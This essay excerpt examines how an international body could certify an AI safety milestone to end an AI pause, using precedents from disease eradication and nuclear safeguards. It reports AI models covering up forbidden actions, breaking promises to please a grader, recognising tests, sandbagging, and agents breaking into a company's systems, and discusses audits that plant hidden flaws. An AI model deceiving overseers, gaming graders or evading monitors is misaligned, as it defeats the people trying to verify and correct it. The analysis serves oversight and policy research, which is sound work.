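An independent inquiry still saw a danger in how regulators use such approvals. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) discusses a criticism of "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and everyone treats a pass as a guarantee of safety. The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and leave the method to the operator. This gives the operator more reason to look for hazards the rules omit, but compliance is harder for the regulator to check.

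The IAEA's later missions to Japan mainly reviewed the new regulator, the NRA. In January 2016 an IRRS team of 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff concluded that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed more skilled staff (Nuclear Engineering International). The team also called for changes to the law on inspections, a problem the 2007 team had identified. This time Japan acted, and in January 2020 a follow-up team reported that the country had strengthened its inspections. The advice was much the same in 2007 and 2016, so the accident probably did more than the reviewers to bring about the change.

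Another IRRS team visited Japan from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and Japan received the team's report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Fifteen reactors had restarted before the report arrived.

At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the restart decision was separate from the IAEA's advice. An OSART spent 14 days at Units 6 and 7 in 2015, at the government's invitation (IAEA (2015)). When reviewers returned in 2017, their leader said TEPCO had addressed several issues. The NRA approved the two reactors' safety plans that December, but later barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant because of security failures.

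The NRA lifted this order in December 2023. IAEA security experts arrived in March 2024, too late for their advice to affect the decision (Publicnow, 2024). TEPCO still needed the local government's support. The governor of Niigata said on 21 November 2025 that he was willing to accept the restart (JAIF, 2025), and TEPCO restarted Unit 6 in January 2026.

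## Which conditions for certification hold for AI systems

If an agreement made a safety milestone (a stated result in AI safety) the condition for ending an AI pause, the body certifying it would benefit from the advantages that helped earlier certifiers. The smallpox commissions had most of the advantages listed in the table, and their finding has held up.

| Condition | A case where it held | AI systems in late 2026 |
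|---|---|---|
| The hazard shows itself | Smallpox, through its rash | Sometimes |
| It appears within a known time | Ebola, within 21 days of infection in most cases | No |
| Someone can measure surveillance sensitivity | Polio, roughly | Only for flaws planted on purpose |
| The subject does not adapt to the test | Smallpox, polio and Ebola | No |
| The judges are independent of the judged | Smallpox, in part | In part |
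| The judges have full access | Smallpox in Indonesia | In part, if the company agrees |
| A mistake can be reversed | CFC inhalers, through yearly decisions | Only while few people hold the model |

### Flaws without a rash or an incubation period

Some AI misbehaviour is easy to see. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Cover-ups make the record of past behaviour less reliable. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, advised companies to treat the tools that record AI systems' actions as critical to security (METR, *Updates*).

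A model that behaves well for the wrong reason is harder to detect. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking and point out that the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. They behave differently when the grader is mistaken or absent, which is also when good behaviour matters most.

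Polio can spread undetected, but a long enough chain of infections will probably paralyse someone. No comparable process exposes the flaw in a reward-seeking model. The flaw appears when circumstances change, which could happen tomorrow or in ten years, so no fixed waiting period can serve the same purpose as the 42-day wait for Ebola.

A certifying body could count tests instead of days. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent tests without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000. But if people gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it could still fail about 10,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

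### Models that recognise a test

That assumption is already doubtful. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, found almost no misbehaviour, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more, so the original score had made it look better than it was. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses this follow-up as a case study.

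Højmark and colleagues studied how training can produce this kind of problem. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in one training run, which did not include safety training, and further trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

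The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the described reward grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

The researchers checked their method on three models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified which was which. The result covers only certain coding tasks and versions of an older model that had no safety training, so it does not establish that the models people use today would break the same promise. Newer models do show some signs of the tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes,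 even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

Tests for reward-seeking can fail in the same way as other tests. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that a grader and a user wanted different things, the model treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. This is one reason they put the information into training documents instead.

When a test reveals a fault, the developer will usually train the model to correct it, and the test may then no longer be reliable evidence. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training older Claude models on cases similar to a particular test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better and carried over to quite different situations. Alignment training can therefore generalise, but Lindsey's overall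 assessment seven months later was that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent for certifying a subject that adapts to the test. But a government has to decide to deceive inspectors, whereas ordinary training can produce a model that passes tests for the wrong reason without anyone at the company intending it. An honest developer could therefore submit a dossier that is wrong.

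### Audits with planted flaws

In India, smallpox searchers reported chickenpox cases, which showed that they were really looking. Researchers can test AI auditors in a similar way, by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it.

Anthropic ran an early exercise of this kind. One team secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scorers used in training. Four other teams received the model and a sample of its training data, and had to find the cause of its odd behaviour. Three succeeded, but four attempts at one flaw are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

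*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a larger game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team examined ten models without knowing which ones were sandbagging. The researchers concluded that they could not estimate a detection rate from this game either, because a team that has learned the answers cannot repeat it blind. Several techniques looked promising only afterwards, when the people using them already knew what to look for.

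Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the auditor in *AuditBench* to get a usable sample. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, and the combinations gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was correct.

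| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that gave the model many varied texts to continue | 58.0% |
| A tool that had the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour about 85 per cent of the time when the researchers had planted it through documents describing it. The tool's overall average of 58 per cent implies a rate of only about 31 per cent for models trained on examples of the behaviour. A certifying body that tested its auditors on the first kind of model would greatly overestimate how often they would detect the behaviour in the second.

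Repeating an audit does not remove these blind spots. With chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. The other auditor's summaries raised the count for deference to 41 but lowered the count for animal welfare to 37. Using both methods would therefore find more than using either one twice, much as sewage sampling adds to the search for children paralysed by polio.

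Even the 58 per cent figure overstates the auditor's reliability. The agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and always made ten guesses, so the experiment does not show how often it would raise a false alarm about a model without one. Even if investigators could discard every wrong guess, a clean audit at 58 per cent sensitivity would raise their confidence that the model lacked such a flaw from 50 per cent to only about 70 per cent.

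The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But a certifying body would also audit models much stronger than Llama 3.3. Nobody knows whether flaws that arise by accident in training are as easy to find as those that researchers plant.

### What copying and looking inside can add

In some respects, AI systems should be easier to certify than the absence of a virus or a secret uranium plant. An auditor can copy a model and repeat the same test many times, changing one detail at a time. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of the same model opposite information about the grader and compared their behaviour, which inspectors could not do with a government. Auditors with access can also examine the model's internal activity. Testing whether auditors find deliberately planted flaws gives a rough measure of how sensitive their methods are, whereas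 the IAEA publishes no estimate of its chance of detecting a secret nuclear programme.

These are real advantages, but running one test a thousand times still covers only one situation. If the model recognises the test in one run, it will probably recognise it in the others.

Examining models' internals has also helped less than many researchers hoped. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On comparable models trained on examples, they made almost no difference. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on work likely to help safety within 18 months. The Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda,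 Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language have worked better, and Anthropic already uses them in its monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Auditors need these tools more than before because they are losing another source of evidence, the reasoning that models write down as they work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

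For now, copying and inspection are better suited to comparing models and testing auditors than to proving that a model has no dangerous flaw.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Certifying AI systems depends on what companies let outsiders see. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

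METR's main assessment that autumn concerned the speed of AI research at Anthropic rather than the safety of a model, but it is a good test of outside access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

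The public can read this conclusion but cannot check most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss more serious because another expert might have read it differently.

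The access still revealed a difference that the public could not have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

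The IAEA keeps its evaluations of individual states confidential for similar reasons. But governments jointly own the IAEA and sit on its board, whereas METR is a private American charity that works at the company's invitation. A rival government asked to end a pause based on a redacted report would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that nobody should rely on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building shared with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to a foundation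 whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the money was meant for METR. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time.

METR addresses some of this in its published policies. It is funded by donations, tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford more staff. The best evidence of its independence is that it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed survey.

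Gyges's criticism therefore overstates the problem with METR's judgement, but is right about its authority. An evaluator that depends on the company for access may be willing to criticise a report but unable to insist on seeing a document. The smallpox commissions also had close ties to the campaign, but in Indonesia the members chose where to go, and the government let them.

### Taking back a mistaken certificate

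If the ozone treaty's experts had overestimated the readiness of a new CFC-free inhaler, the Parties could have allowed more CFCs the next year. The withdrawal of type 2 polio vaccine was much harder to undo because manufacturers had stopped making it.

A mistaken decision to certify an AI system may or may not be reversible. A company that holds the only copies of a faulty model can switch it off. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Governments could reinstate the pause, but developers would keep whatever they had learned in the meantime about building stronger systems.

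A mistaken certification can also do more harm when research is faster. METR's estimate implies that in the last year Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace, and METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the speedup. At that rate, a mistake that took a year to discover would allow a much larger advance than it would have in 2024.

Finke imagines governments raising the limit on training computation gradually, which would keep each mistake smaller. This works only if a flaw becomes visible before the next increase, and a reward-seeking model might show no sign of one until it had escaped effective oversight.

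### Why a quiet pause says little about later systems

The smallpox commissions could treat a period without cases as strong evidence of eradication, because any virus still spreading would have been the same one that had caused the earlier cases. If an AI pause lasted five years and no AI system caused serious harm, that record would mainly be evidence about the systems in use during those years. The purpose of ending the pause, however, is to train systems that do not yet exist.

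Højmark and colleagues' experiment is a small example of how badly such evidence can carry over. Both versions of o3 came from the same training run. Someone who had tested only the early version would have found a modest response to the grader's preferences and had little reason to expect the very large response in the later one. More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, and the recent decline in written reasoning suggests that a monitoring method can lose sensitivity from one generation to the next.

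The lack of harmful incidents could also be a result of the pause. If companies kept their strongest systems away from important work during the pause, those systems would have had fewer chances to do harm.

Finke notes that AI models would continue to improve under a cap on computation, because data and algorithms would get better. These improvements would make monitoring harder, since a clean record from the first year might not apply to models trained in the fifth. But they would also give researchers a series of new systems on which to test their methods. If researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted how each system would behave in unfamiliar situations, that would be better evidence about the next one than any number of years without an accident.

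Even then, someone would have to decide how far the evidence extends. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its finding of very low sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also covered future models within a stated scope, according to a review by METR (2025). Extending a finding this way is reasonable for a model only slightly different from those tested. The argument would be weakest for the first large training run after a pause, which is the run governments would most want the certificate to cover.

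## A certification procedure for one AI safety milestone, step by step

Suppose the Parties to an AI pause agree to raise their cap on training once auditors can reliably find hidden harmful goals in models of a stated size. A model has such a goal if it would pursue a damaging aim in some situations and conceals this when people question it. The procedure below uses made-up numbers to illustrate the details negotiators would have to settle.

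The milestone is about auditors rather than any particular model, because the models developers would train under a higher cap do not exist yet. The Parties can measure how good the auditors are beforehand and then require a clean audit of each new model. They would also need other exit conditions, because finding a harmful goal does not remove it, and an auditor looking for one learns little about whether criminals could misuse the model.

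### Wording the criterion

The Parties would have to define "reliably" in numbers. They might require auditors to find at least 80 per cent of the flaws that other researchers plant in test models, and to raise false alarms about no more than 10 per cent of the models without a planted flaw. Without the second figure, auditors could pass by reporting a hidden goal in every model.

The stated size should be above the cap in force, since governments will use the certificate to allow larger models. This is feasible because companies have already trained models above any likely cap, and planting a flaw in one of them takes little computation. But computation becomes a worse measure of size over time, because less of it is needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained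 two years into a pause would match one trained at the start with nine times as much computation. The criterion should therefore also name some existing models and cover only new models with similar ability.

Smallpox officials narrowed their criterion in much the same way, and the narrower criterion did not cover virus held in laboratories. AI auditors could also find that a narrow criterion had been met while other dangers remained.

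The Parties could instead limit the risk itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactors, which is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Such a limit would be closer to what governments care about. But nobody has figures for hidden goals in AI systems comparable to engineers' long records of how often pumps and valves fail.

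### Appointing the judges

Smallpox officials looked for commissioners from the countries that would suffer most from a mistake. For an AI pause, the United States and China could each nominate a third of the judges, and the other Parties could nominate the rest, including a few people who doubt that audits work.

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Its conditions bar AI companies from owning or governing the evaluators or having other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings. Companies should also use several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. A certifying body could adopt all these rules.

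Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who know the largest models best, because they work for the companies that built them. The ozone treaty's committees admit company employees, but the inhaler companies' interests at least conflicted with one another. Under a training cap, nearly every large developer would gain from a finding that ended the cap. Company staff could therefore answer the judges' questions but should not vote.

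### The dossier and the blind test

The auditing teams would submit a dossier on their methods, including every test they had failed. The country reports in the smallpox campaign served a similar purpose. The dossier could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk stays below a set limit. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has helped publish a template for a safety case on cyberattacks.

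Applicants tend to submit favourable evidence, and companies may want to keep some information secret. The judges should therefore count missing information against the applicant, as the methyl bromide committee eventually had to.

The blind test would carry more weight than the dossier. Researchers who had no contact with the auditors would prepare 80 models, plant a different flaw in each of 40 and leave the other 40 alone. Rival states could plant the flaws for each other's auditors, since each would have a reason to make the test hard. A state that wanted the pause to continue might plant flaws that nobody could find because they had no effect. A check used by Sheshadri and colleagues would prevent this. They ran each of their models through 50 scenarios to confirm that it showed the planted behaviour.

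The flaws must also be new to the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on some models with six of their 14 behaviours, and included those six in their overall results. This is acceptable when comparing tools, but it would make an examination too easy.

### What 34 out of 40 would prove

Suppose the auditors find 34 of the 40 planted flaws, or 85 per cent, and raise no false alarms. Developers then train 200 new models, half of them with a hidden harmful goal. The auditors catch 85 of those 100 and miss 15, so 115 models pass, and 100 of them are sound. A model that passes therefore has an 87 per cent chance of having no such goal.

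A second team, equally good and fully independent, would catch all but about two of the 15 flaws that the first team missed, and confidence would rise to 98 per cent. But suppose neither team can detect ten of the 100 flaws, perhaps because both use the same tools. If each team still finds 85 flaws, it finds 85 of the 90 detectable ones. Together the teams then miss little more than the ten undetectable flaws, and confidence reaches only 91 per cent.

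| Assumptions | Confidence after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| One team, 85% sensitivity, even prior | 87% |
| The same, allowing for sampling error in 34 of 40 | 77% to 95% |
| Two fully independent teams | 98% |
| Two teams, 10% of flaws invisible to both | 91% |
| One team that finds natural flaws half as often as planted ones | 63% |
| One team, 90% prior chance of a hidden goal | 43% |

Forty cases are too few to measure sensitivity well. At 95 per cent confidence, a score of 34 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 70 to 94 per cent. Auditors whose true rate was only 80 per cent would score 34 or more about 29 per cent of the time.

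The criterion therefore has to specify whether 80 per cent means the score or the true rate. If the Parties want no more than a 5 per cent risk of passing auditors whose true rate is 80 per cent or lower, the pass mark has to be 37 out of 40. Auditors with a true rate of 85 per cent would pass only about 13 per cent of the time. A test with roughly 370 planted flaws would give them a four-in-five chance of passing while keeping the same 5 per cent limit. That is a lot of models but not an absurd number, since *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases.

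Testing more planted flaws would not show whether natural ones are equally easy to find. In *How to train your model organism*, the auditing agent did much better on models that often put their bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. Among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less of the bias to one of the tools. A flaw that arises by accident in a well-made commercial model may be hard to find for the same reason. But among models with a racial bias, the more accurate ones revealed more. Sheshadri and colleagues' flaws were also artificial because they trained each model to play a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 that had the flaw.

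The certifying body could reduce this doubt by including flaws that developers had found by accident in earlier models and kept secret from the auditors. But there may be few of these, and they would all be flaws that somebody had managed to find.

### Verdicts, the vote and the default

The judges should have three verdicts available: the auditors meet the criterion, the auditors do not meet it, or the judges cannot assess them. If the auditors do not meet it, the judges would list what was missing, as the smallpox commissions did. In this example they would ask for a larger test. Unlike the smallpox commissions, the judges must also be free to report that they know of no method that would be good enough. Otherwise the procedure would push them towards approval.

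Governments would then vote on whether to raise the cap. It would stay in place unless the United States, China and two-thirds of the other Parties voted to raise it within 90 days. This would be safer than agreeing in advance that the cap rises automatically after a positive finding, as UN sanctions on Iran lapsed in 2016. Inspectors in Iran could count dismantled centrifuges, but a finding about auditors is much less certain.

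With this default, a few governments could keep the pause going after it had served its purpose, as happened with whaling. The Parties could require any government that voted no to name the exit condition it considered unmet. Governments would still be free to vote no, but the requirement would expose any that had changed their reasons.

### A first relaxation that governments can undo

The first increase should be small and cover few models. With one team, each new model has a 7.5 per cent chance of having a hidden harmful goal and passing its audit. If results are independent across models, the chance that at least one such model passes is 54 per cent after ten models. Two teams with the shared blind spot would reduce this only to 41 per cent.

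The Parties might therefore triple the cap but allow only three training runs in the first year. With two teams, the chance of at least one miss would still be about 15 per cent. That is far too high if a miss could be catastrophic, so companies would have to keep the new models in secure facilities and treat them as possibly harmful even after a clean audit. Starting small would avoid the risk that the polio programme took with its worldwide switch, though a first year without incidents would not prove much.

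The certificate should last one year, like the exemptions for CFC inhalers and the IAEA's broader conclusion. To renew it, the auditors would have to pass a new test on the latest models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them, which is a good reason to require regular renewal. Developers will object that they cannot plan expensive data centres around a one-year certificate. The Parties could let monitored runs finish if the certificate expires, but should not do so when auditors have found a serious failure.

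The Parties should agree on the grounds for reinstatement before the first increase, which the polio programme failed to do. These could include the discovery of a harmful goal that the audits had missed, or a failed yearly test. Both draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt superintelligence development, would let the head of an international body tighten the cap immediately for 30 days. To keep the tighter cap after that, the first draft requires a majority of a council. The later draft gives the United States and China a veto, so either country could end a reinstatement after 30 days. The snapback of sanctions on Iran had a better default because no veto could block it.

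Reinstatement would also have to cover the use of faulty models, since a lower training cap does not affect models that already exist. It should require an investigation, because a harmful incident alone is not enough evidence. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose.

### Who could do the job

The UN's scientific panel has the broadest membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks it to synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with thematic briefs as needed. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists 40 people from all five UN regions, including people from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The Inquirer reports that they serve three-year terms and that the UN chose them from more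 than 2,600 candidates. It also quotes an American official who refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. A government that took this view would not accept the panel's certification.

Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like this lose authority unless they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The panel's September brief suggests that it can be frank. After AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, the panel concluded that stopping them did not ensure that people could control more capable agents. But the brief assessed one incident, which is very different from running a blind test on 80 models.

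The *International AI Safety Report* also summarises research. AISI published the first edition in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries. The 2026 edition involved 29 nations, the UN, the OECD, the EU and more than 100 experts, according to Foxxe Labs' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the report and the panel would not be fully independent.

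The network of government AI institutes has the most relevant experience. It was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, and China is not a member.

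| Body | Present mandate | Members | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Summarise research for governments | 40 experts | Existing research |
| Writers of the *International AI Safety Report* | Summarise research on AI capabilities and risks | Over 100 experts, with 29 nations and three international bodies | Existing research |
| Network of AI institutes | Improve and share methods of evaluation | Nine countries and the EU | Some members test companies' models |
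| New agency in MIRI's first draft | None until states create it | All Parties, with a council of 15 | Legal right to code, data and models |

None of them could do the whole job now. It might be most practical for the network's institutes and Chinese counterparts to run the tests and a small commission of outsiders to judge the results. Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five Chinese institutions that together do work similar to the institutes'. A new agency would have clearer authority, but states might take years to create it.

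### The powers in two proposed treaties

MIRI's first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would rely on existing institutes.

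| | MIRI's first draft | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the threshold | Forbidden, with possible exemptions | Allowed under audit |
| Who changes the threshold | Agency staff, with a majority of the council | AI safety institutes |
| Who tests models | Agency officials | Public institutes, with access to models' inner workings |
| Who stops a dangerous run | The agency orders a pause | Member states, once the institutes find the risk unacceptable |

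MIRI's draft gives the agency strong inspection powers, and the agency could use its tests of permitted models to decide whether to change the cap. But the draft sets no pass mark for raising it. Oddly, an exemption for something like medical AI needs two-thirds of the council, while a change to the general cap needs only a majority of the members present and voting. A valid meeting requires only ten of the 15 members, so six votes could raise the cap for everyone.

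Scher and colleagues' later version fixes this by requiring the United States and China to agree to any increase. In the first draft, a smaller training run is approved if 30 days pass without the agency responding or asking for more time. In the later version, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing.

The conditional treaty would be easier to start, because the institutes already exist. Its weakness is an unclear burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but states must pause development only if the institutes determine that it is unacceptable. The institutes will often be unable to establish either, and the text does not settle what happens then. Under the illustrative procedure, a verdict of "unable to assess" would leave the cap in place. The treaty also has no voting rule for institutes that disagree.

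### Would the certifier be captured, or never say yes?

Developers would have a lot of money at stake in the certifier's finding, and their governments might want certification too. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, show how easily a new body can neglect such conflicts of interest. The panel's preliminary report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts, and included no declarations of members' interests. It also relied heavily on evidence from developers, despite warning about developers assessing themselves. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They recommend pooled funding, published declarations and a standing committee that can make members with a conflict step aside.

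A blind test with a fixed pass mark would help more than disclosure, because a biased judge could not easily turn 30 correct answers into 37. But a friendly certifier could let auditors take ten tests and report only the best result. Auditors with a true detection rate of 80 per cent have about a 3 per cent chance of scoring at least 37 out of 40 on one test, and about a 25 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten. The body should therefore announce every test in advance and publish every result. It could still favour the auditors through its choice of flaws, so rivals should plant them.

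The opposite worry is that no responsible scientist would ever sign the certification. When the UN panel released its preliminary report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). AISI said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. If certification required a guarantee of safety, scientists would refuse it indefinitely.

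The judges in this procedure would answer an easier question, whether auditors find at least 80 per cent of planted flaws, and good auditors could pass a large enough test. But a yes would mean less. Governments would still have to decide whether that detection rate justified three more training runs, given the doubts about natural flaws, and they might reasonably refuse. If auditors kept failing, the pause would continue because nobody had learned to find hidden goals, which is the situation the pause was meant for.
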